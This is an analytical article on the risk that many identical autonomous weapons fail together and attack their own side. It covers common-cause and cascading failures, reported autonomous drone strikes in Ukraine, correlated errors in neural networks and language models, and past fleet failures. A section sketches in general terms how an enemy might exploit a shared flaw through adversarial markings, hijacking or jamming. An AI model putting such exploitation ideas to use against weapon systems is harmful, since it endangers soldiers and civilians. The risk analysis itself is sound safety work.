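# Mass fratricide and cascading failure in autonomous weapons

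## What the danger is and which weapons it concerns

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets that no person has individually chosen. Such weapons might fail by committing mass fratricide, in which a single cause leads to many attacks on friendly forces within a short time. This is a concern because militaries field large numbers of identical weapons that run the same software.

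Suppose an army has three hundred loitering munitions in the air along a front. A loitering munition is a flying weapon that searches an area for a target and destroys itself in the attack. These munitions carry software that recognises enemy armoured vehicles in camera images. Overnight, several of the army's own brigades weld a new kind of cage armour onto their vehicles. From above, the cages resemble the enemy's, so the software classes the friendly vehicles as hostile. One munition dives on a friendly column. Others that pass over such columns do the same, because the first attack doesn't change their software. The operators may have no radio link to call the rest back. By the time a brigade works out that the fire is coming from its own side, dozens of munitions may have struck.

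There is no public record of mass fratricide by autonomous weapons, so the case for taking it seriously has to rest on how the weapons work, calculations based on their numbers and reach, and what happened when other machines failed together.

### Fratricide, unintended engagements and human control

In this debate, fratricide means a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, commonly called friendly fire. Nuclear planners use the word for the destruction of an arriving warhead by the explosion of another from the same side. Faulty target recognition can also endanger civilians, because software that mistakes a friendly troop carrier for an enemy one may make the same mistake with a bus.

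The wider term is unintended engagement. DoD (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, defines it as the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". The definition also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Even an attack on the enemy can qualify if the people in charge did not intend it. Paul Scharre's (2016) *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes an armed drone on patrol during a crisis. The drone fires on an otherwise legitimate enemy target when its commanders wanted no shooting.

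Scharre also distinguishes three kinds of human control. A semi-autonomous weapon does a task, then waits for a person to approve the next step, so it attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon does the same, but nobody can watch and intervene in time, usually because it has no communications link. Specialists often describe the human as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", respectively.

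His household example is a thermostat. In an empty house, it runs fully autonomously, and the owner learns on coming home whether it worked as it should. If the owner connects it to a phone, it becomes a supervised system whenever the owner is looking and can change the setting. The kind of control therefore depends on the machine, the link and the person together. If a supervised weapon's link fails, nobody controls the weapon from then on, unless its designers have made it stop.

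The Defense Department counts supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon because they can select and attack targets without further input. It defines them as autonomous weapons whose operators can end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur".

### Choosing a target and following one

Many weapons guide themselves over the last stretch to the target, which makes it easy to misjudge which ones are autonomous. Scharre compares two that attack radars. The American HARM anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar by itself after launch, but its crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes and its seeker covers a small area, so if used properly it will hit the radar the crew intended. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that stays up for more than two and a half hours and searches a wide area for radars. Its crew needs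 only a rough idea of where radars might be. Scharre classes the HARM as semi-autonomous and the Harpy as fully autonomous, although the two could in principle carry the same seeker and targeting software.

The Defense Department also draws the boundary at target selection. A semi-autonomous weapon may search for, track, identify and rank targets and time the shot, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. The operator may choose a single object or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Choosing a general class of target, such as a model of tank, does not qualify, because the weapon would then select the individual targets.

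Real cases can fall between the two. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive leaves unclear whether drones that now search the area for single tanks are still attacking the group that the commander picked. This matters a good deal for fratricide, because the swarm is now matching vehicles against a category, and a friendly tank that has driven into the area might also match.

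In Ukraine both armies routinely use the semi-autonomous arrangement, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and designates a target, and software then keeps the drone locked on it for the final seconds, even after jamming has cut the radio link, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A drone that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer, but it differs in its software and in whether a person made the final decision.

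Some weapons are semi-autonomous only by design choice and operating procedure. The Altius, a drone made by the American firm Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. An army could probably turn a fleet of these drones into autonomous weapons with a software change and an order, without buying new aircraft.

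### Where the idea came from

Scharre is the main author of the idea. He led the Defense Department group that drafted the first version of the US directive in 2012, according to the think tank's introduction to his *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). In April 2015, in the week of a UN meeting on autonomous weapons, he set out the worry in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*. He argued that an autonomous weapon might work perfectly 99.99% of the time and fail very badly the rest of the time. When the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, its crews could at least reach the machine and disable it. If a weapon malfunctions or an enemy hacks it, operators who cannot reach it might have to watch it fire until it runs out of ammunition. He warned of the "frightening prospect of mass fratricide on the battlefield" and compared it with the "flash crash"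 of 6 May 2010, when an automated stock sale interacted with high-speed trading programs and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes.

The article gave the idea a few sentences. The report of February 2016 gave it an argument. Autonomous weapons, Scharre wrote there, bring a "novel risk of mass fratricide", in which a great many of them would attack their own side. He named these possible causes:

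- hacking;
- manipulation of the weapon's behaviour by an enemy, who learns how it reacts and tricks it into reacting wrongly;
- unexpected interactions with the environment;
- simple malfunctions or software errors.

The last two can happen without an enemy. He saw only the scale as new, since soldiers have always shot at their own side by mistake. But soldiers err in different ways, and he thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would make exactly the same mistake. A flaw in one weapon's software is probably present in every identical weapon. Militaries therefore have to consider the damage potential of all the copies operating together, meaning the harm they could do before someone corrects them or they stop by themselves.

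John Borrie approached the problem through the study of industrial accidents. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, his 2016 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes a failure, which may be harmless, from an accident, which is a failure that harms people whom nobody meant to harm. Borrie pointed out that a failing weapon may still function, but "in a very altered way". Mass fratricide requires this kind of failure. A munition with a dead motor falls into a field and threatens few people, whereas the munitions over the caged vehicles have working motors, cameras and warheads, and they attack exactly what their software has classed as a target.

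Borrie listed more causes than Scharre did. They include badly designed controls, poor training, and automation bias, which is the tendency of operators to accept a machine's judgement without checking it. They also include changes in the surroundings after launch, such as friendly troops moving into an area that was empty when the weapons took off. He also noted a gap in the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. If planning software on the ground becomes closely involved in choosing targets before launch, a definition that covers only what the weapon does after launch may miss some of the ways things can go wrong.

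In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre compared a failing autonomous weapon to a runaway gun, a machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. The comparison illustrates the loss of control well, but it fits a single weapon better than a fleet, because a worn part in one machine gun does not make all the others run away at the same time.

### One shared cause or a chain of failures

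The flash crash and the shared software flaw are different kinds of event, though writing on the subject tends to treat them as the same. The software flaw leads to a common-cause failure, in which several units fail from one cause without affecting one another. The flash crash is a cascading failure, in which one unit's fault causes the next unit to fail.

Scharre gives a small example of a common cause. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line, and all their onboard computer systems shut down. Every aircraft had the same latent fault, a flaw that has no effect until a particular condition, its trigger, occurs. Crossing the line triggered the fault in each aircraft separately; the failure did not spread from one to another. Testing had not covered a crossing, even though everybody knew the date line existed.

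His example of a cascade is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where each failure helped cause the next, though among the parts of one plant rather than among separate machines. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water got through and the reactor began to overheat.

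The munitions over the caged vehicles would have a common-cause failure, since each would misidentify the vehicles on its own. If the munitions also exchanged target reports, so that one false identification drew others to the same column, there would also be a cascade. Cutting the links between the weapons would then stop the cascade but not the shared misidentification. Most of Scharre's argument about mass fratricide concerns the shared flaw and would hold even for weapons that never communicate. The flash crash is closer to a cascade, because the trading programs reacted to one another.

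### From hypothetical weapons to fielded ones

In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", and UNIDIR put the number of deployed systems that deserved the name at few, if any. One exception was the Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s and which Scharre's own report classes as fully autonomous. At least 30 countries also had defensive systems with supervised autonomous modes by 2015, according to Defense One. But the Harpy attacks radars, which are few and easy to tell from everything else, and the defensive systems shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft with a crew at hand. Nobody had publicly reported autonomous weapons searching for people or vehicles along a front.

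An early claim of that sort came from Libya. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that engaged retreating fighters and supply convoys without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this, as Just Security notes, and the question remains open.

In June 2026 Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test in Ukraine two years before. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two soldiers died. A longer account, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024 and adds that the drones cut their communications link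 before they began to search. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". There was no video feed, and his company has not repeated the trial.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats the deaths as established and as probably the first of their kind. But the account comes from one man who sells drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine fields no such weapons. If he described the test correctly, the drones had instructions to destroy whatever they found and did not try to tell friend from enemy. Ukrainian troops' only protection was then the choice of area and the drones staying inside it. A Ukrainian patrol that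 strayed into the area would have been in danger from weapons that were working as intended.

The evidence is better for the attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation of the attack that The New York Times published on 24 August. The drone that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. They were Molniyas, a small Russian type, and had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. Inside, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, a consumer product that costs a few hundred dollars. The module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified which kinds of objects to attack. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's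 reporters the wreckage of two such drones. The wreck of the one that killed the three does not appear in the article, and the evidence for that drone is the word of the Ukrainians who examined it.

Investigators believe that an operator programmed the drones to fly to a petrol station and that the software picked the final target there, most likely propane tanks. A person had therefore already narrowed the choice considerably, which puts the case closer to the boundary of autonomy than talk of machines deciding whom to kill suggests. It still seems to count as autonomous under the American definition, because the operators gave the drone a category of object and did not designate a specific tank.

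The deaths may have had little to do with target selection. According to Hindustan Times, the drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people who were sheltering there. A miss like this is not evidence that the software mistook people for propane tanks. The circumstances of the flight matter more for mass fratricide, because Russia launched such drones at the city in waves and no operator could have recalled them once they were in the air. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones at Zaporizhzhia since May, whereas the experiment near Bakhmut was a single one. Meduza reports that Ukraine has been running its own tests in Crimea, with no reported deaths.

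Militaries now buy drones in numbers far larger than groups of six or ten. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the leading companies in a competition (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). An earlier round led to orders for about 30,000, and the aim is more than 200,000 by 2027. The programme centres on cheap one-way attack drones. Harper does not describe them as choosing their own targets, so on present evidence they should not count as autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in 2026 that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV). The same story quotes targeting doctrine approved that April, according to which future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt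 completely autonomous systems".

If that happened, a flaw peculiar to one company's software would still affect only that company's drones, not all 60,000. Nine companies share the top places in the competition, and an even split would give each of them fewer than 7,000 drones. Components shared between companies would raise the number one fault could affect, and some are already on sale. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law offers a target-lock module, priced from $150, that can be attached to other companies' drones.

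## How one fault reaches every copy

A mistake in an autonomous weapon's software is in every copy from the first day, while other shared material is added later, some of it just before launch. Weapons of one type typically share seven things that can carry a fault: program code, a trained model that recognises targets, a type of sensor, a target library, the settings of their IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which friendly forces use to identify themselves to one another, mission files, and the channel that delivers updates.

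### What the copies share

Testing removes most of the mistakes in a long program, but rarely all of them. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. Even at the lower rate, a program of a million lines would contain 100 to 500 errors. NASA got the space shuttle's code down to zero errors, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and took teams of engineers to check. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. Most of the errors left in a weapon will never matter. The rest are latent faults, and identical programs that receive identical inputs will run into them in the same way.

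The software that recognises targets is often a neural network, which learns from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers train it once and install the result in every weapon, so flawed examples can cause the same fault in all of them. If most of the training pictures of enemy tanks show snow and most pictures of friendly tanks show grass, the network may learn to associate snow with the enemy, and an inspector will not find this in the code. Letting the weapon attack only when the network is confident may not help much. In an experiment that Scharre describes, networks were given images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, and classified them as animals or other objects with a stated confidence above 99.6%. Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a white paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, adds that such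 software behaves very unpredictably when it meets something that was not in its training.

Sensors of the same type also share weaknesses. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an account of a UNIDIR report by Arthur Holland Michel, describes a hypothetical robot whose camera software was trained in the glare of a desert test range and misreads the reflection of a headlight on a foggy morning. It also describes a demonstration from October 2020, in which a sensor company executive presented an algorithm that could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets. Presumably any other unit with that camera and software would have made the same mistake.

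A weapon's target library holds descriptions of targets, such as a radar's signals or a tank's shape, which the weapon compares with what its sensor detects. If an analyst enters a wrong description, every weapon that loads the library will have it. A correct description can also endanger friendly forces. Russia and Ukraine both operate versions of the T-72 tank, so an entry for it would match vehicles on either side.

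IFF equipment should catch such cases, if the weapon carries it. The weapon sends a coded query, and a friendly aircraft or vehicle replies with the right code. This works only while both hold the current codes. If a unit loads yesterday's codes into a whole batch of weapons, those weapons will get no valid replies from friendly vehicles, and they will attack if they treat that as a sign of hostility. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had classified the aircraft as a missile, and IFF did not correct the error. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, either the aircraft's transponder failed or the battery could not receive its signal. An official American report, which Scharre quotes, found that the Patriot's IFF "performed very poorly" and that many training exercises had already shown this.

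Mission files set where and when a weapon may attack, including the borders of its search area, the time it must stop, and places to avoid. If a planner prepares the same files for a group of weapons, a wrong coordinate moves the search area for all of them. In the reported test near Bakhmut, a mistake of this kind would have removed the Ukrainian troops' main protection.

All this material reaches the weapons through an update channel, which may be a radio network or a soldier who carries a laptop from launcher to launcher. The channel is meant to keep the weapons identical, so it can repair a fault or introduce a new one in every unit within hours.

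### What sets a fault off everywhere at once

For a shared fault to cause mass fratricide, its trigger has to reach many weapons within a short time. If the fault took effect in one weapon this week and in another the next, operators would have time to notice the first bad attack and ground the rest.

A date triggers a shared fault with the most precise timing, because an error in handling dates takes effect in every weapon at the same moment, wherever the weapon is. A fault tied to a place affects each weapon when it arrives there. The computers on the eight F-22s all failed at the date line because the aircraft were crossing it on the same deployment. Weather is less precise, but fog or fresh snow can cover a whole sector of a front in one night and expose every camera-guided weapon there to conditions its software wasn't trained on.

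A new type of friendly vehicle is most dangerous when an army fields it suddenly. If the brigades with the cage armour had converted one vehicle a month, few other vehicles would have been at risk when the first mistaken attack happened. Slow change can also do harm. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how recognition software becomes less accurate when the world changes and nobody retrains it. A change of uniform can be enough to make the software misidentify combatants. Because the weapons all carry the same trained model, they all lose accuracy at the same time.

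An update can trigger a fault as well as spread one. A new version may contain a fault that takes effect at the next launch, or it may expose an old one in a different component. For example, new contrast settings could improve the camera's images but make them unlike those the network was trained on.

Jamming can cut satellite navigation and radio links for every weapon along a front at once. The weapons then all switch to backup methods, such as comparing the ground below with stored images. Crews and testers probably use those methods less than the normal ones, so faults in them may go undetected for longer. A drone whose position estimate is off by a few kilometres could search for the enemy behind its own side's lines, and the same error in the backup software could send the others there too.

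### What an enemy could do with a shared flaw

Weather or a date can trigger a flaw regardless of the state of the battle. An enemy who knows of the flaw can wait to trigger it until the largest number of weapons is in the air, or until the other side's troops are moving through the search area.

An enemy can exploit a flaw through deception, by feeding false input to the sensors of a weapon that is working as built. According to Eckersley, markings on an object can make a network misclassify it, so that a harmless object looks like a threat or the reverse. Every weapon with the same trained model has the same weakness, so an enemy has to discover it only once. Wreckage can help an enemy find it. Any other drone with the code that Ukrainian specialists read from the Zaporizhzhia wreck would presumably attack the same kinds of objects. But deception is hard on a large scale because each weapon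 has to detect the false signal or altered object, and this has to happen near the weapon's own side to cause fratricide.

Eckersley warns that someone who can seize control of one drone or artillery piece with automated targeting may be able to seize all of them, because they share code. He also expects people to take longer to notice a takeover when they are far from the weapon, and to find it harder to correct without a physical off switch. Scharre points out that a soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces can dismiss it as an obvious trick, but a weapon lacks the common sense to do so. Both writers reason from what shared code makes possible, and neither documents a case of an enemy turning a fleet on its owners. How far an intruder could get would depend on details that armies keep secret, such as whether the weapons accept any data after launch.

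### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Reliability engineers have a simple way of expressing how much of a risk is shared, called the beta-factor model. They use it for backup equipment, where the point of having several pumps or generators is that one still works when another fails. The model divides a unit's failures into those that happen to it alone and those from a cause that makes every unit fail. Beta is the share of a unit's failures that come from the shared cause. If each unit fails with probability q, then:

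- the chance that a given unit fails by itself is (1 − beta) × q;
- the chance that the shared cause makes all units fail is beta × q.

Suppose an army launches 1,000 weapons on each mission, and each weapon has a 0.001 chance of failing by attacking the wrong target. If the failures are independent, the army should expect an average of one per mission, since 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Two or three in one mission would not be surprising, but ten or more would happen in only about one mission in nine million. This figure comes from the binomial formula, which gives the probability of each possible number of independent failures.

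If beta is 0.1, each weapon still fails with a probability of 0.001, but a tenth of that, 0.0001, comes from the shared cause. The expected number of failures per mission is still one, with 0.9 from individual causes and 0.1 from the shared one. But about once in 10,000 missions, all 1,000 weapons fail together, which raises the chance of ten or more failures more than 900-fold.

| Beta | Expected failures per mission | Ten or more weapons fail |
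|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about once in 9 million missions |
| 0.01 | 1 | about once in 100,000 missions |
| 0.1 | 1 | about once in 10,000 missions |
| 1 | 1 | once in 1,000 missions |

Even a beta of 0.01 makes a large difference, and a good record is weak evidence that beta is low. An army that tests its weapons one at a time could measure the failure rate of 0.001 quite accurately and learn nothing about beta. With a beta of 0.1, it could fly 1,000 full missions and have a 90% chance of never seeing the shared cause.

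The example is heavily simplified. It assumes that the shared cause affects every weapon or none. The 2011 tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant came close to that, disabling 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators, according to Scharre, but weapons spread along a front will not all meet the same fog or the same vehicles. The example also counts every failure as an attack on the wrong target, without specifying whether that target is friendly, although many shared faults would only keep the weapons on the ground. It assumes that nobody intervenes during the mission. Finally, it gives each mission the same small chance of disaster, independent of the last. Real latent faults tend to have no effect for a long time and then recur until someone fixes them, and an enemy would choose the mission deliberately.

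The beta of 0.1 is only an illustration, and there appears to be no public estimate for any autonomous weapon. Most of the simplifications make the example too pessimistic, but beta could be well above 0.1 for mistaken attacks, as opposed to failures in general. Unlike a worn motor bearing, which usually affects one drone, a fault in the targeting software is in every copy, and only differences in what the weapons encounter keep them from failing together.

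### Whether separately written programs fail separately

An army that buys weapons from several makers might hope that each maker's software has different flaws. Software engineers have relied on the same hope in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each output. The method should work best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

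For Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the work with each other. The program made a simplified weapon decision. It had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already come through several million tests.

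Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. One arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

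Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson had warned that results from one small program might not extend to others. They had also said that several versions could still be more reliable than one, though less so than if the versions failed independently. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at all for software that must almost never fail.

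Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment forty years later in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI coding agents in place of the students. They gave the old specification to 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Programs from different agents, or in different programming languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

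Variety still helped: when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each one. If rival weapon makers now use the same few AI tools to write their code, their products could contain the same mistakes even if the companies share no code.

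### Whether people and image networks make the same mistakes

The interceptor program applied explicit rules to numbers. A munition that hunts vehicles has to recognise them in images, and here the best-known comparison is by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*. They needed a measure that does not confuse shared mistakes with shared competence. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images even if their errors are unrelated, since 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Their measure, error consistency, takes this chance agreement out:

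error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two observers fail on the same images no more often than they would by chance, and a score of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the three main experiments, ten volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car or chair. The pictures were deliberately difficult: line drawings, black silhouettes, and images that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

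In all three experiments, the networks shared more of their mistakes with each other than people did. On the images with mismatched textures, error consistency averaged 0.331 between pairs of people. It was 0.068, hardly more than chance, between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, but 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, which was modeled on the brain. Two other networks, one with 18 layers and the other with 121, reached 0.793 on the line drawings.

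Using a different architecture therefore did little to prevent the same errors. But the networks were all trained on the same photographs, so the comparison doesn't measure how much their errors would overlap if each developer had used a separate set.

People do not err independently either. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports an average error consistency of 0.489 for ten people who classified silhouettes, with pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Scharre's claim that people's mistakes are idiosyncratic is true only in comparison with machines. Even that comparison may understate how much soldiers' errors overlap, because the volunteers worked alone, whereas soldiers in one army learn from the same recognition charts and hear the same warnings over the radio.

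Later networks err somewhat more like people, though a clear gap remains. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and vision models. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distorted pictures by how difficult people found them. People's errors overlapped more with other people's than with any model's, and models that combine vision with language came closest. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used artificial images designed to provoke disagreement. Pairs of people agreed on 81.3% of them, while 17 networks that the images did not specifically target agreed with people on 67.3%. A person who checks a network's targets might therefore catch mistakes that a second network would repeat. As Scharre notes, the same difference makes it harder for operators to predict where the network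 will go wrong.

### What language models add

The largest comparisons of AI systems concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 of them. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those of different origin. In terms of the beta-factor model, progress may make each system fail less often while making a larger share of the remaining failures common to all of them. Whether the risk of a joint failure then rises or falls depends on which change is larger.

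Part of the overlap may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten groups of tests. They ranked pairs of models by how different their writing was, measured by how much space a compression program could save by compressing two texts together. Even the most different pairs shared wrong answers more often than chance would explain, though the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

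Three further studies found strong overlap in models' errors on quite different tasks. When the models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) failed, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research in which people answered different questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave 15 models quantities to estimate and found an average error correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme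 values. Models of the same family were not noticeably more alike than models of different families.

### How much of this applies to weapon sensors

No study in this group tested a weapon's sensor, so the figures cannot serve as values of beta. The language-model results are the least transferable because those models learn largely from the same public text, while a weapon maker can collect at least some of its images privately. The statistic that Kim and colleagues use also means little for weapons that sort vehicles only into hostile and not hostile, because two such weapons that are both wrong about a friendly tank have necessarily given the same wrong answer. It matters more how often both are wrong about the same tank, and error consistency comes closer to measuring that.

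The image results are more relevant, but they come from still photos of everyday objects. A loitering munition views a vehicle from above, perhaps through a thermal camera, at angles that change as it approaches. Two munitions will rarely get the same view, so even perfect copies might classify the same vehicle differently. That should make real failures less uniform than the 1,000 simultaneous ones in the example.

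Networks also share errors on images other than everyday photographs. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) tested several networks on dermatoscopic images, which doctors take with a magnifier to examine skin. Every network misclassified the same 823 images, where chance would have produced about three at most. The paper points to ambiguity in the images, which mislead experts too. A muddy vehicle in a thermal image could well be ambiguous in the same way, so another manufacturer's network or a soldier at a screen might also misidentify it.

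Whether drones from different makers share the same faults probably depends a lot on where the makers get their training data. Pictures of an enemy's vehicles in combat are harder to get than pictures of cars and chairs, so companies that supply the same army may use the same collection, especially if the army provides it. They may also work from the same written requirements and load the same target library. In that case, drones from the nine companies at the top of the Pentagon's drone competition could differ much less in their mistakes than in their airframes. Separate data and different kinds of sensor would probably help more than a different brand, since fog that blinds a camera affects radar much less.

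## Fleets of machines that have failed together

No army appears to have published figures on how often its autonomous weapons fail together, but fleets of other machines have failed together in public. Since 2007, shared faults and single events have halted fighter aircraft, drone boats, show drones and driverless taxis, sometimes more than a hundred at once. These cases give some idea of what triggers a joint failure, how much of a fleet it affects and how long recovery takes.

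Some faults stop a machine, so that it goes idle, lands or loses the instruments it needs to carry on. Others leave it working but doing the wrong thing, and mass fratricide requires a fault of this second kind. If the three hundred munitions along the front all shut down instead, the army would lose them and perhaps the battle, but it would not be attacking its own brigades.

### Fighters and drone boats that stopped

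The F-22 fighters that failed at the International Date Line were flying from Hawaii to Japan in February 2007, on the type's first overseas deployment. About a third of the way through the 12-hour flight, according to Time, their satellite navigation and communications links began to malfunction. Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, told CNN that the aircraft had lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications. The pilots tried to reset the systems but couldn't, so they followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. Shepperd said that bad weather or separation from the tankers could have put the aircraft in real trouble. Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* reproduces the CNN transcript.

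Sources disagree about how many fighters failed. Scharre gives eight, The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) gives six, and Neowin's *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* gives twelve. The Air Force's own account, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), gives no number for the failed flight but reports that ten F-22s reached Japan a week later, over two days. Six or eight therefore seems more likely than twelve.

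The failure was also less complete than in Scharre's account, in which every onboard computer system shut down. One pilot could still contact the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, from the air, and the Air Force reported only a software problem in the navigation system and declined to specify its cause. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* attributes the fault to the jump in longitude at the date line, from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east, and not to the change of date. Lockheed Martin had a patch within 48 hours, but the Air Force had to correct about 87 aircraft, most of which had presumably never crossed the line.

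In a May 2025 test, the US Navy was trying to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats from a combat ship off California when more than a dozen of them failed to carry out their missions, according to *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* in The Wall Street Journal (Holliday et al., 2025). The boats relied on Lattice, Anduril's software for directing groups of uncrewed machines. The boats that failed had rejected their inputs and automatically gone idle as a safety measure. They drifted and became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

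Reports differ here too on how many boats failed. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reads as if all 30 went idle, while The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* also gives "over a dozen". Anduril itself mentions only "several", according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. If the Journal's numbers are right, roughly 40% of the boats failed.

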